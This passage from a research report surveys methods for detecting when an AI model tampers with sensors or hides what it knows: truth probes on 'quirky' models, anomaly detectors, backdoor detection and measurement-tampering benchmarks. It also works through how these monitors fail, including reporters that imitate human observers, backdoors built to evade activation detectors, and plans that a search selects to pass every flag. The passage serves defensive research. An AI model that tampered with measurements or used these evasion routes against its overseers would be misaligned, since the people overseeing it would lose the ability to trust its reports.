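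Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each set separately, which produced 96 "quirky" models. They ranked the questions by difficulty, using measures such as the size of the numbers in a sum. In the main test, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and checked whether the probes could find the true answers to the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates a situation in which people can label only easy cases and the model is honest on those.

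On Alice's questions, the truth and the model's output are the same, so a probe can learn to track either one. The same ambiguity makes it hard to train a direct translator instead of a human simulator. Bob's questions show which of the two a probe has learned. Mallen and colleagues measured this as the share of a performance gap that the probe recovers:

share recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

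On hard questions, a probe that learned Bob's answers in Bob's prompts had an average AUROC of 0.53, and a probe that learned the true answers in Alice's prompts averaged 0.87. The best method reached 0.79, closing about 75% of the gap between them. When the probes could train on questions of every difficulty, the best method closed 89% of the gap.

These results support the first premise of the disagreement rule, that some candidate tracks the model's belief, but they depended on the probe's layer. Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead.

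They also depended on labels. CCS, which trains without them, recovered 54% of the gap. CCS is attractive mainly because it can train on questions nobody can answer, but when Mallen and colleagues included such questions, its share fell to 15%. On one model, when the prompts came in many styles, the share CCS recovered fell from 67% to zero, while the best supervised method's fell only from 87% to 83%. However, CCS rarely learned to follow Bob's answers. When it failed, it usually did badly on Alice's questions too, so people would have had some warning.

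The test favours probes in one respect, because a quirky model answers correctly whenever it sees Alice's name and so clearly has the right answers available. Mallen and colleagues note that another kind of model might always use a method that doesn't track the truth but gives wrong answers only where people can't check. Their experiments don't cover that case.

### Measuring distance from normal

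Mallen and colleagues also built an anomaly detector for the quirky models. It never sees any of Bob's questions during training, and it works as follows:

1. Train a truth probe on every layer of the model, using Alice's easy questions.
2. For each question, list the outputs of all these probes as log-odds, a scale on which 0 means 50% and large positive numbers mean near certainty. Call the list x.
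3. From Alice's easy questions, compute the average list, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each entry varies and which entries rise and fall together.
4. Score a new question by its distance from the average, taking the usual variation into account.

The score is the Mahalanobis distance:

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Dividing by the covariance (the Σ⁻¹ in the formula) gives more weight to departures in directions where the probes' outputs usually vary little. Suppose there are two layers, and on trusted questions each probe's output has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. If both probes give 1 on a new question, the distance is about 1.0. If one gives 1 and the other gives −1, the distance is about 4.5, even though neither value is unusual by itself.

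Mallen and colleagues present this as mechanistic anomaly detection, but the detector also responds to conflict among truth probes. This could affect the results, because a middle layer might still represent the true answer while a late layer represents Bob's. The formula allows for this effect, but the published scores don't show how much it contributed.

The detector had to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's. Its average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe, and it was nearly perfect on most sets. It did worse on the questions about capitals, authors and science, where the models behaved similarly under both names.

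These scores are high, but distance is only a proxy for "a different reason". It grows with any difference in the chosen features, whether or not that difference affects how the model arrives at its answer. A new name in the prompt or a harder question can increase it. The distance might also stay small if a model uses its ordinary features to produce an answer for a new reason. Neyman's objections to looking for outliers among activations apply here too.

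Difficulty also makes it hard to set a threshold. AUROC compares hard questions only with other hard questions, but in practice people would choose the threshold using the easy questions they trust. If hard questions look unusual, a threshold that flags 1% of the easy ones could flag most of the hard ones, including those the model answers honestly. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge this problem. EleutherAI, the research group behind the quirky models, later plotted one model's activations on the city-population questions. Bob's questions differed from Alice's along one direction, but Alice's hard questions also differed from her easy ones along another, which makes the concern realistic.

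### What changed when the names varied

In 2024, EleutherAI pointed out that every normal prompt in the first experiment contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob", so a detector could get a perfect score by checking which name appeared. A realistic trigger for bad behaviour would probably be much less obvious.

The group therefore created 16 names that call for correct answers and 16 that call for the faulty method. Only four of the "Alice-like" names appeared in the trusted set, and the test used the other twelve. The original detector did significantly worse after this change, which suggests that the names had helped it in the first experiment, although a good truth probe should ignore them.

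EleutherAI then tried many other detectors on Mistral 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. Each detector combines a set of features with a rule for scoring how unusual they are. The main features were:

- **Activations**, taken directly from the model's layers.
- **Attribution**, an estimate of how much the balance between "yes" and "no" would change if some part of the network had its average activation instead of its actual one.
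- **Probe shift**, which compares the effect of such a change on the model's output with its effect on a probe that predicts the output from an earlier layer.
- **A misconception probe**, trained to tell common misconceptions from correct statements.

Attribution is closer to a model's reason for its answer, because it concerns the parts of the network that affect that answer. The scoring rules included Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which checks whether an example lies in a sparser region than its nearest neighbours do.

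The researchers tested online and offline detectors. An online detector has access only to trusted examples and scores each new input as it arrives. An offline detector can also use patterns in a collection of unlabeled test inputs. The best online detector, which applied the Mahalanobis distance to activations, had an average AUROC of 0.87. The best offline detector, which used directions in which the test inputs vary more than the trusted ones, reached 0.94. The online score matters more for the vault because the first successful theft may be the only one.

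Results varied widely across question sets. On questions about whether one sentence supports or contradicts another, the Mahalanobis distance on activations scored 0.57, barely better than guessing, while one attribution detector scored 0.94. Activations did better on most other sets. Combining the two methods lowered the average score from 0.87 with activations alone to 0.85 when their features were joined and 0.84 when their scores were averaged.

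The misconception probe averaged only 0.64. It scored 0.91 on city populations but 0.41 on addition, which is worse than guessing. A probe for general truthfulness may not classify a faulty method of adding numbers as a misconception.

EleutherAI also tried to detect a different kind of anomaly, images altered slightly to fool an image classifier. Measuring distances between activations detected these images with an AUROC of around 0.8 in an ordinary classifier, but did no better than chance in one hardened against such attacks.

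### No detector worked everywhere

Johnston and colleagues extended this work in 2025 to a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added more features, including those from sparse autoencoders. These autoencoders break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A detector can then count the active features that never appeared in the trusted set.

The best online detector averaged 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. The best offline detector averaged 0.94 and 0.79. The online results by task were:

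| Questions | Mistral: average detector | Mistral: best detector | Llama: average detector | Llama: best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.86–0.96 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.89–0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres | 0.80 | 0.95 | Did not learn the error | Did not learn the error |
| Whether sentences agree | 0.74 | 0.96 | Did not learn the error | Did not learn the error |
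| Science | 0.52 | 0.64 | Did not learn the error | Did not learn the error |
| Tone of reviews | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Llama did not learn to behave differently under the two kinds of name on three of these sets, so a detector had little to find there. The averages still include those sets, which makes detection on Llama look worse than it was. But Llama did learn the error for city populations, and the detectors still performed close to chance. Johnston and colleagues suggest that anomalies may be harder to detect in models trained on more text, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

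Almost all of the easy science questions had the answer "true" and almost all of the hard ones "false", so the detectors had to ignore a large but harmless change. The city-population questions had the same imbalance, and detectors worked despite it on Mistral but not on Llama.

Three detectors that used activations seem to have made the same distinctions, so trying all of them added little variety. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with those of a sparse-autoencoder detector. The Mahalanobis scores had a correlation of only 0.60 with those of an attribution detector. Attribution was worse overall, but it sometimes worked modestly where activations failed completely.

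Activation detectors also did well mainly where the average activations for the two kinds of name were far apart. This is some evidence that they detect separation between contexts more than differences in reasoning. Further evidence comes from modular addition (where the total wraps around, like hours on a clock), on which Mistral hardly learned to change its answers, yet the detectors still separated the names almost perfectly. They may have found a real internal difference that had little effect on the answers, or they may have detected the names themselves. Either way, the detectors would have flagged mostly ordinary behaviour.

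Bob's faulty method often gives the correct answer. In EleutherAI's tests, the Mahalanobis detector did about as well on those questions (0.87) as on the ones where his answer was wrong (0.86). This result is more encouraging for the original idea of mechanistic anomaly detection, because an anomaly detector is supposed to flag a faulty method even when its answer is correct. However, a detector that responded only to names would show the same pattern.

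The detectors scored clearly lower in later tests, so the early result of 0.95 isn't a reliable general estimate. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the later tests used different features and left out some question sets. Johnston and colleagues conclude that these detectors may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses will need better detectors and more realistic tests.

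EleutherAI replaced parts of the network's activity on an "Alice" prompt with activity from the matching "Bob" prompt, and found a connection between two late layers that seemed to play a large role in switching behaviour on several question sets. This method needs known examples of the anomaly, so it can't serve as an alarm. But the result suggests that a mechanism existed even where distances between activations did not reveal it.

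### Hidden triggers in 2026

More recent evidence comes from backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* tests three kinds in language models: a simple trigger, a complex, context-dependent trigger, and a trigger in a model designed to evade detectors that use activations.

On the simple trigger, every method did well once the model had learned the backdoor thoroughly, with AUROCs of at least 0.94 for the main ones. On a harder backdoor, the Mahalanobis distance of the activations performed close to chance, even though the model reliably misbehaved when triggered. The paper's own method, which doesn't depend on activation patterns, was nearly perfect on all three kinds of backdoor.

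These are the developers' own results on backdoors they added by fine-tuning, and other kinds of backdoor may be harder to detect. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines Gaperon, a family of public models whose makers built in harmless triggers for safety research. It argues that backdoors from a model's original training may use the model's normal circuits instead of creating new ones. If so, detectors that look for unusual activations could miss these backdoors, and success on fine-tuned backdoors may not carry over to them. This is an experimental counterpart to Kumar's worry that the same circuits might produce both normal and tampered results.

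### Measurement tampering

Quirky models give wrong answers without any interference with a sensor. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, 2023) presents four datasets that are closer to the vault problem. Each input comes with several measurements of an outcome, and a language model learns to predict them. The task is to turn that model into a detector of whether the outcome really happened.

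The first dataset directly imitates the vault. It contains short Python programs in which a list called the vault starts with a diamond in it, and a protector and a robber then perform various actions. Three measurements check whether the vault contains something as shiny as a diamond, something as hard as a diamond, and something that prints as "Diamond". In one program, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and the protector has changed the vault so that the other two checks always succeed. All three measurements then indicate a diamond even though the vault no longer contains one.

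Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive. In a real positive, all the measurements are positive and the diamond is there. The AUROC in these tests measures how well a method ranks real positives above fake ones. It excludes cases where some measurement already shows a problem, because those don't need a special detector.

The data is split into a trusted set, where every measurement matches the truth, and an untrusted set, where some may not. In the diamond data, trusted programs use only 29 simple types of action, which can't fool all the sensors. Untrusted programs can also use 76 harder types. In the untrusted training data, 10% of the programs are fake positives, 40% are real positives, 35% have only negative measurements, and 15% have mixed ones. The detector can be trained on all the measurements, but not on the truth about any untrusted program.

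The other three datasets follow the same plan:

| Dataset | Measurements | Trusted set |
|---|---|---|
| Generated stories | What an auditor would learn from a bank's website, a call to the bank and its transaction records about whether an AI met its profit target | Simply written stories from a narrower set of prompts |
| Text properties | Whether a rewritten text contains positive emotions, predictions or a film reference | Texts without edits that imitate these properties for another reason |
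| Function correctness | Whether a program passes each of its tests | Programs of four lines or fewer |

The simplest methods train a model to predict the measurements, using either the trusted set alone or all the data. Roger and colleagues compared these baselines with several more specialized methods:

- *Probing for evidence of tampering* trains a probe to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones with conflicting measurements. The hope is that failed tampering resembles successful tampering inside the model.
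- *Dirtiness probing* trains a probe to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted positives. It relies on fake positives being stranger than real ones.
- *Probing after concept erasure* removes the direction in the activations that indicates whether all the measurements are positive, then trains a probe on the trusted set.
- *Exclusion fine-tuning* leaves out part of the untrusted data when training the model's overall prediction, so that this prediction may depend on the common cause of the measurements instead of on separate acts of tampering.

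On the diamond dataset, four methods beat the baselines. Roger and colleagues write in their discussion that none came close to a probe trained on the true answers, but their summary table lists four that did. Probing for evidence of tampering was the best method on the stories, though it was still far from perfect, and some baselines ranked fake positives above real ones. The same method also beat the baselines on text properties. On function correctness, no method did much better than the baselines, and even predicting the test results was hard (AUROC 0.77).

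Dirtiness probing is the closest of these methods to an anomaly flag, since it looks for departures from trusted cases. Exclusion fine-tuning resembles the Alignment Research Center's two-sensor idea because both use the common cause behind several readings. Exclusion fine-tuning did well on the diamond tests but badly on the story tests, so the idea has mixed support at best in this simple form.

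The most successful method, probing for evidence of tampering, uses disagreement among sensors instead of among features inside the model, so its training data must include some failed tampering attempts. If an AI always fooled all the sensors or none of them, there would be no conflicting measurements to train the probe on. The text and program datasets may understate the method's potential because failed tampering in them doesn't leave strong evidence.

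The benchmark has other limits. Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering themselves instead of training an AI to tamper, and they used language models with at most about seven billion parameters. In the stories, GPT-4 supplied both the auditor's findings and the supposed truth about the profit. Johnston and colleagues later used a similar division into trusted and untrusted data, but focused on flagging unusual behaviour instead of training a model to predict the true outcome.

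### Classifiers trained to disagree

DivDis trains classifiers to give varied answers. The measurement tampering benchmark looks like a natural test for it, but neither Lee and colleagues nor Roger and colleagues tried the method on tampering.

The most closely related experiments use disagreement among classifiers to detect inputs unlike the training data. *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (2020) trains each classifier on a labelled set of familiar examples and an unlabelled mixture of familiar and new ones. All the unlabelled examples get the same arbitrary label, which is different for each classifier. For familiar examples, this label usually conflicts with what the classifier learns from the labelled set. If training stops early enough, the classifiers still classify familiar examples according to the labelled set but give new examples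 the arbitrary label, so they disagree mainly about the new ones.

The score is the average distance between the classifiers' outputs. With too little diversity, the classifiers agree about new inputs and fail to flag them. If training continues too long, they also disagree about familiar inputs and cause false alarms. Choosing how many candidates to include in a disagreement flag involves the same trade-off. Here the researchers could manage it by stopping training to control diversity.

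Like DivDis, this method needs unusual examples, which would be hard to collect for the vault. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a way to diversify classifiers without a separate set of them. That could remove this obstacle, but the classifiers would still detect novelty. They might disagree about the harmless sleeping gas as much as about a looped recording, in which case they would share the anomaly flag's main weakness.

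### Conflicts that conceal nothing

A conflict between a probe and a model's output is easy to interpret as a sign that the model is hiding something. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this interpretation on two older language models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They asked each model factual questions directly and also trained linear probes to recognize correct answers, then looked at how confident each was when the two differed. They identified three kinds of conflict:

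- **Confabulation:** the output is confident and wrong, while the probe is unsure.
- **"Deception":** the output is confident and wrong, while the probe is confident and right. Liu and colleagues use this term because earlier work did, and don't claim that the models intended to deceive.
- **Heterogeneity:** the probe does better on some kinds of question, and the output does better on others.

In most conflicts, either the probe or the model's answer was uncertain. Only one of the three datasets, a collection of true and false claims called CREAK, had a substantial number of "deception" cases, and it also had many cases where the probe was wrong. GPT-J's direct answers to CREAK were 50.4% accurate, which is close to guessing, and Liu and colleagues think better prompts would probably change the pattern.

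Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. A difference in calibration can trigger a disagreement flag by itself. Suppose a model's output gives a false statement a 0.95 probability of being true and a probe gives it 0.5. The gap of 0.45 would exceed a threshold of 0.4, even though the probe has not detected a hidden answer. A threshold of 0.6 would ignore this case but still catch a conflict between 0.95 and 0.05.

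The heterogeneous cases suggest that probes and outputs each contain information that the other lacks. On science questions, GPT-J's direct answers were 84.1% accurate and its probe was 88.6% accurate, but a weighted average of their predictions was 90.5% accurate. If the output only left out information that the probe could read, adding the output would not be expected to improve on the probe alone.

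These models are far weaker than current ones, and what newer models represent may relate to what they output in more complicated ways. Liu and colleagues compared a probe with an output, while a disagreement flag compares probes with each other, but probes can also differ in calibration or work better on different questions. The politically loaded answers that Canavan and colleagues found in 2026 are a more recent reason not to treat every confident conflict as hidden knowledge.

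### Two flags, no common test

None of these studies scores a disagreement flag and an anomaly flag on the same inputs. Mallen and colleagues came closest by applying truth probes and an anomaly detector to the same models. But they judged the probes by whether their answers were true, and the detector by whether it could separate Bob's questions from Alice's. They did not calculate an AUROC for disagreement between probes as a flag.

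Such a test would first have to define a bad case. If every answer from Bob counted as bad, an ideal disagreement flag would miss the answers his faulty method happens to get right, because they match the truth. If only his wrong answers counted, an ideal anomaly flag would raise false alarms on his right ones. Johnston and colleagues report separate results for questions where Alice and Bob agree and where they disagree, so a test could score both flags under either definition.

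Even that comparison would not test the flags on the case that motivates both, a model that learned by itself to make its sensors look right. None of these experiments tests that case either, because researchers chose the errors in the quirky models, the triggers in the backdoored ones and the tampering in the diamond programs.

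## Whether the two flags can be combined

No published study appears to combine a disagreement flag with an anomaly flag and measure the result. The case for combining them therefore rests on arithmetic, on what each flag detects, and on evidence from related systems. Running both is natural because each can catch some thefts that the other misses, but people then have to decide what to do when only one goes off.

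### Three simple rules

People could reject a plan if either flag goes off, or only if both do. They could also use one flag to decide which of the other's alarms to examine first.

Consider an invented example with 10,000 plans, 100 of which tamper with the sensors. The disagreement flag catches 80% of the tampering and the anomaly flag catches 90%. Each also goes off on 5% of the 9,900 harmless plans, which is 495 false alarms. If the flags make their errors independently, the plans divide up as follows:

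| Flags that go off | Tampered plans | Harmless plans | Share tampered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 72 | 25 | 74% |
| Anomaly only | 18 | 470 | 3.7% |
| Disagreement only | 8 | 470 | 1.7% |
| Neither | 2 | 8,935 | 0.02% |

The "either" rule catches 98 of the 100 tampered plans and raises about 965 false alarms, while the "both" rule catches 72 and raises about 25. Compared with the anomaly flag alone, "either" catches 8 more tampered plans and raises 470 more false alarms, or about 59 for each extra catch. This is worthwhile if missing a theft is more than 59 times as bad as examining a harmless plan. Christiano and colleagues similarly reject an action if any one of their reporters reports tampering.

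Sorting is useful when people have limited time. Suppose they examine every plan that raises an anomaly flag, starting with those that also raise a disagreement flag. The first 97 plans contain 72 tampered ones, and the remaining 488 contain 18. If people examine all 585, they catch the same 90 as with the anomaly flag alone, but find most of them much sooner. If they stop after the first 97, they catch the same 72 as under the "both" rule.

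*Agentic Ensemble with Vision-Language Models for Visual Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a system that sorts its cases in a related way. It uses a slower vision-language model only when its detectors disagree, so even a highly anomalous image gets no extra analysis if they agree. This makes sense if the detectors are right whenever they agree. But in the vault, probes that all imitate people would agree during a successful theft, so the plans they agree on still need checking.

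### Why the errors would overlap

The independence assumption is probably too optimistic. If the disagreement flag also misses all ten of the tampered plans that the anomaly flag misses, the "either" rule misses 10 plans, the same as the anomaly flag alone, and could still raise 965 false alarms. The "both" rule catches 80 instead of 72, because every tampered plan that sets off the disagreement flag also sets off the anomaly flag.

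Real flags would probably fall between these extremes. Suppose s of the 100 tampered plans are certain to get past both flags, and the remaining errors are independent. The expected number that "either" misses is:

misses = s + (20 − s)(10 − s) / (100 − s)

This gives 2 when s is 0 and 10 when s is 10. With only five plans in the shared blind spot, it gives 5.8, nearly three times the 2 it gives under independence.

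Any trick that fools the predictor itself belongs in this blind spot, since both flags miss it.

The flags may also share errors because they use the same activations. If the model encodes a theft in a form that linear probes can't read, an anomaly detector that measures simple distances between those activations may miss it too. The correlations that Johnston and colleagues found between detectors don't show how often this happens, because they compare performance across tasks and layers. Two detectors can do equally well on a task while missing different inputs. To measure the overlap, researchers would have to count how often both flags miss the same tampered input. Combining even somewhat independent signals may not improve detection, as the attempts to combine activations with attribution showed.

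Using the same trusted set for both flags is another risk, because one mistake in preparing it can disable both. If the set contains undetected thefts, the anomaly flag can miss the trick behind them, and people may discard the probe that tracks the model's belief. Having different people prepare a separate trusted set for each flag would reduce this risk, though both groups might fall for the same trick.

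*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a system for detecting AI-generated images. The system uses three detectors based on different kinds of evidence, so that their errors have some chance of being uncorrelated. Together they produce five scores, but the paper doesn't claim that these scores are independent. Mallen and colleagues point out that a method for eliciting knowledge can be useful even if it is no more accurate than existing sources, as long as its errors are decorrelated from theirs.

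False alarms can overlap too. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar conditions in reinforcement learning, notes that models trained on the same data often disagree more where that data offers little support, so it treats disagreement as a sign of uncertainty rather than a complete measure of how anomalous an input is. If truth probes behave similarly, a harmless but unprecedented plan could set off both flags. If all 495 false alarms coincided, requiring both flags would raise 495 false alarms instead of 25, and accepting either would raise 495 instead of 965.

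### Explaining why the probes agree

A deeper combination would apply mechanistic anomaly detection to the probes themselves. The Alignment Research Center's definition allows the behaviour to be any numerical property of a model's output, so nothing prevents people from choosing agreement among probes:

agree(x) = 1 if every probe gives at least 0.9 to "the diamond is safe", and 0 otherwise

On the trusted set, agree(x) would almost always be 1. People would look for an explanation of this regularity and check whether it covers each new plan. They would flag a plan if the probes disagreed or agreed for an unusual reason.

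This combination is an inference from the definition, and nobody seems to have tested it. It is close to an idea in the vault report that led to mechanistic anomaly detection, which is to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect, for instance, that a diamond in the room after ten minutes will probably still be there after eleven. Christiano and colleagues argue that a direct translator's answers meet such expectations because the predictor has internal structure that corresponds to them, and the translator exposes this structure. A human simulator may give identical answers, but they meet these expectations largely because it searches for a consistent story that fits the video.

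Christiano and colleagues think of a reason as a way to verify that the answers are probably consistent. The crudest way is to run the whole computation on many inputs and check the results. There might be a shorter way if one neuron represents "diamond in the room at ten minutes" and another represents "diamond in the room at eleven minutes", because a strong connection between the two would explain why the answers usually match.

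They suggest three ways to use these reasons:

- Prefer reporters whose consistency has a simple reason.
- Prefer reporters that are consistent because of facts about the predictor, rather than facts about the reporter.
- Treat the reason as evidence for the hypothesis, H, that the predictor and the human are thinking about the same reality and the reporter matches up the right parts of their models.

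The third can be written as a rule for updating odds:

odds of H after = odds of H before × P(reason given H) / P(reason given a random reporter)

For example, suppose the odds of H start at 1 to 1,000, and people find a reason that is 10,000 times as likely if H is true as if it is false. The odds rise to 10 to 1. Suppose they then discover that the reporter contains a procedure that searches for consistent stories. The reporter would give consistent answers whether or not H were true, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds return to about 1 to 1,000.

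Likewise, agreement among several probes is good evidence only if it is much more likely when a probe tracks the model's belief than when all the probes derive their answers from the video.

Christiano and colleagues were probably more excited about examining reasons than about any of their other approaches, although they admitted having no good account of what reasons are. They thought a bad reporter might find this test very hard to game. If it devised a clever way to appear consistent, the reason for its consistency would often be its own thinking about what the training process requires, rather than a fact about the predictor.

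### When every probe imitates people

The hardest test for this combination is a theft in which every probe reports what a person would believe. On an ordinary plan, the predictor represents a diamond that stays put and forecasts a video of it. The probes then compute what a viewer would conclude from that video, and all of them report that the diamond is safe. If a thief loops a recording, the predictor represents the recording instead but forecasts the same video, so the computation from the video to the probes' answers is the same as usual.

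An explanation that begins with the forecast video therefore covers the theft, and the combined flag misses it. For the flag to catch the theft, the explanation has to go back to how the predictor represents the vault, so that it no longer covers the theft. But an ordinary anomaly flag on the forecast video would have caught the same theft without any probes. Using two of these probes as the sensors in the two-sensor idea doesn't help either, because the common cause of their answers is the video rather than the diamond.

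Combining the two flags could add more when the question concerns something the sensors don't show. For example, the probes might agree on every trusted plan that no outsider has a key to the vault. No camera image corresponds to this, so the footage contains no regularity for anomaly detection to explain, but the probes' agreement could serve as one.

Mallen and colleagues built the closest existing method, an anomaly detector that checks whether truth probes from all the model's layers show their usual pattern of outputs, but not how those outputs arise. If every probe imitated people and gave its usual confident answer during a theft, the pattern would look normal and the detector would miss the theft.

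Human simulators that agree may be recognizable in other ways. Christiano and colleagues found one in their memory-access example, where the predictor gives tampering a 49% chance and a successful defence 1%. The direct translator treats these events as roughly independent and gives a 0.5% chance that both happen. The human simulator gives each event a 25% chance. Independence would then imply about a 6% chance of both, but the simulator also gives only 0.5%, because a viewer who has one explanation for a safe-looking video has little need for the other. People could look for this unusually strong negative correlation even if the probes never disagreed.

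A bad reporter could hide the pattern by adding a correlation in the opposite direction. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a bad reporter can always cheat in some way like this, because otherwise the consistency checks would be enough to determine the truth.

Several entries in the Alignment Research Center's ELK contest proposed to recognize a human simulator by its resemblance to a model that predicts people's behaviour. The counterexample is a deliberately obfuscated human simulator, which gives the same answers but can't easily be adapted to any other task. Obfuscation might also hide why a group of probes agrees.

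### Whether agreement can clear a new plan

When a new but harmless defence such as the sleeping gas sets off the anomaly flag, the probes may all agree that the diamond is safe. Their agreement can seem like a good reason to override the flag.

Doing this for every anomaly alarm is the same as using the "both" rule. In the invented example with independent errors, the rule clears 470 harmless plans but also 18 that involve tampering. A cleared plan still has a 3.7% chance of involving tampering, compared with 1% for a plan chosen at random.

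The result is much worse if every probe imitates people and the tampering would fool those people. The probes then agree on all 90 tampered plans that the anomaly flag caught. If they still disagree about 5% of the harmless plans it flagged, the rule clears 560 plans, of which 90, or about 16%, involve tampering. That share was 15% among all anomaly alarms, so agreement provides no evidence of safety here.

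If at least one probe tracks the model's belief on that particular plan, agreement among the probes shows that the model believes the diamond is safe. But the anomaly flag is a reason to doubt that any probe does, because it indicates that the model is processing the plan in an unfamiliar way. A probe that tracked the model's belief on familiar plans may no longer do so. Clearing the plan would also be wrong if the predictor were fooled, or if the question didn't distinguish the original diamond from a replica.

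*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) treats probes on activations as a way to detect risk, not to assess context. It reviews earlier work in which probes for harmful content raised false alarms on difficult but harmless inputs. The paper also reports evidence that probes often detect broad signs of a violation but fail to apply a given rule to the situation. Truth probes may behave differently, but if they have similar problems, they may disagree about the plans that people hope to clear.

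It seems safer to let agreement among the probes lower a plan's priority without cancelling its alarm. People could also measure how often the probes wrongly clear an alarm by staging thefts that fool one group of observers but not the organizers. Christiano and colleagues suggest a similar test, in which researchers train reporters on weaker data and then evaluate them against overseers whose judgments weren't used in training. If the probes agreed that the diamond was safe in one staged theft out of five, people would know not to rely on them to clear alarms. A low error rate would be less conclusive, because nobody can stage a theft that is beyond human understanding.

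### What a search does to the flags

The calculations above treat plans as random draws, but a planner searches for the highest-rated plan that raises no flag.

Suppose the planner considers all 10,000 plans in the invented example and rejects any that raise either flag. With independent errors, about 2 tampered plans and 8,935 harmless ones remain. A random choice among these would involve tampering about 0.02% of the time. But suppose the tampered plans get slightly better ratings, perhaps because a fake video can look perfect while a real defence leaves some visible damage. The planner will then choose a tampered plan whenever one remains. Each of the 100 has a 2% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one does is:

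1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The flags are the same, but the risk has risen from about 0.02% to 87%.

A longer search can undo the benefit of better flags. Suppose only one tampered plan in 10,000 passes both flags, and the planner considers a million plans, 1% of which involve tampering. The chance that at least one tampered plan passes is still about 63%. These figures are only illustrative, because plans that use the same trick would tend to pass or fail together. The "both" rule is much worse in a long search, because it would let through 28 of the original 100 tampered plans.

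Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied a related problem in reward models, which score a language model's responses by how much people would like them. They pretrained five models at each of three sizes, using different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times per task. The 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate on familiar data. But on two tasks, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time.

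Combining five reward models made it harder for a language model to exploit errors in their scores, especially if the five came from different pretraining runs. The problem remained because the reward models shared some errors, which optimization amplified. For example, summaries became too short when the training rewarded factual accuracy and too long when it rewarded overall quality. Using the lowest of the five scores, which resembles the "either" rule because a single low score is enough to count against a response, generally worked less well than using the mean or median. These results concern reward models rather than alarms, but similar optimization pressure could in principle defeat checks on a model's activations.

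One possible defence is to keep one flag out of the search. Suppose the planner uses only the disagreement flag and chooses one of the roughly 20 tampered plans that pass it. People then check this plan with the anomaly flag. If the errors are independent, the risk falls from 87% to 10%, the rate at which the anomaly flag misses a tampered plan.

Combining the two flags works only if people stop and investigate when the anomaly flag goes off. If they instead reject the plan and ask for the next best one until something passes, they select for plans that don't trigger the flag. Suppose the top 20 plans are all tampered with, and the flag has an independent 90% chance of catching each one. The chance that at least one passes is then 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

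If people use one flag in the search and hold back the other, the two flags also have to make different errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models overrated responses chosen by another reward model from the same pretraining run. Both flags examine the same predictor, so they could have a similar problem.

A guarantee would be more useful than a high catch rate, since a search can't find an exception if none exists. The anomaly flag's scoring rule would provide a guarantee if people had complete explanations and a clean enough trusted set. The disagreement rule's guarantee also holds under search, but only if one probe tracks the model's belief on every plan the search might reach. Until these conditions hold, people need tests in which someone looks for exceptions. The Alignment Research Center proposes such a test for backdoors, in which a defender must commit to a detection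 method before an attacker decides how to insert the backdoor.
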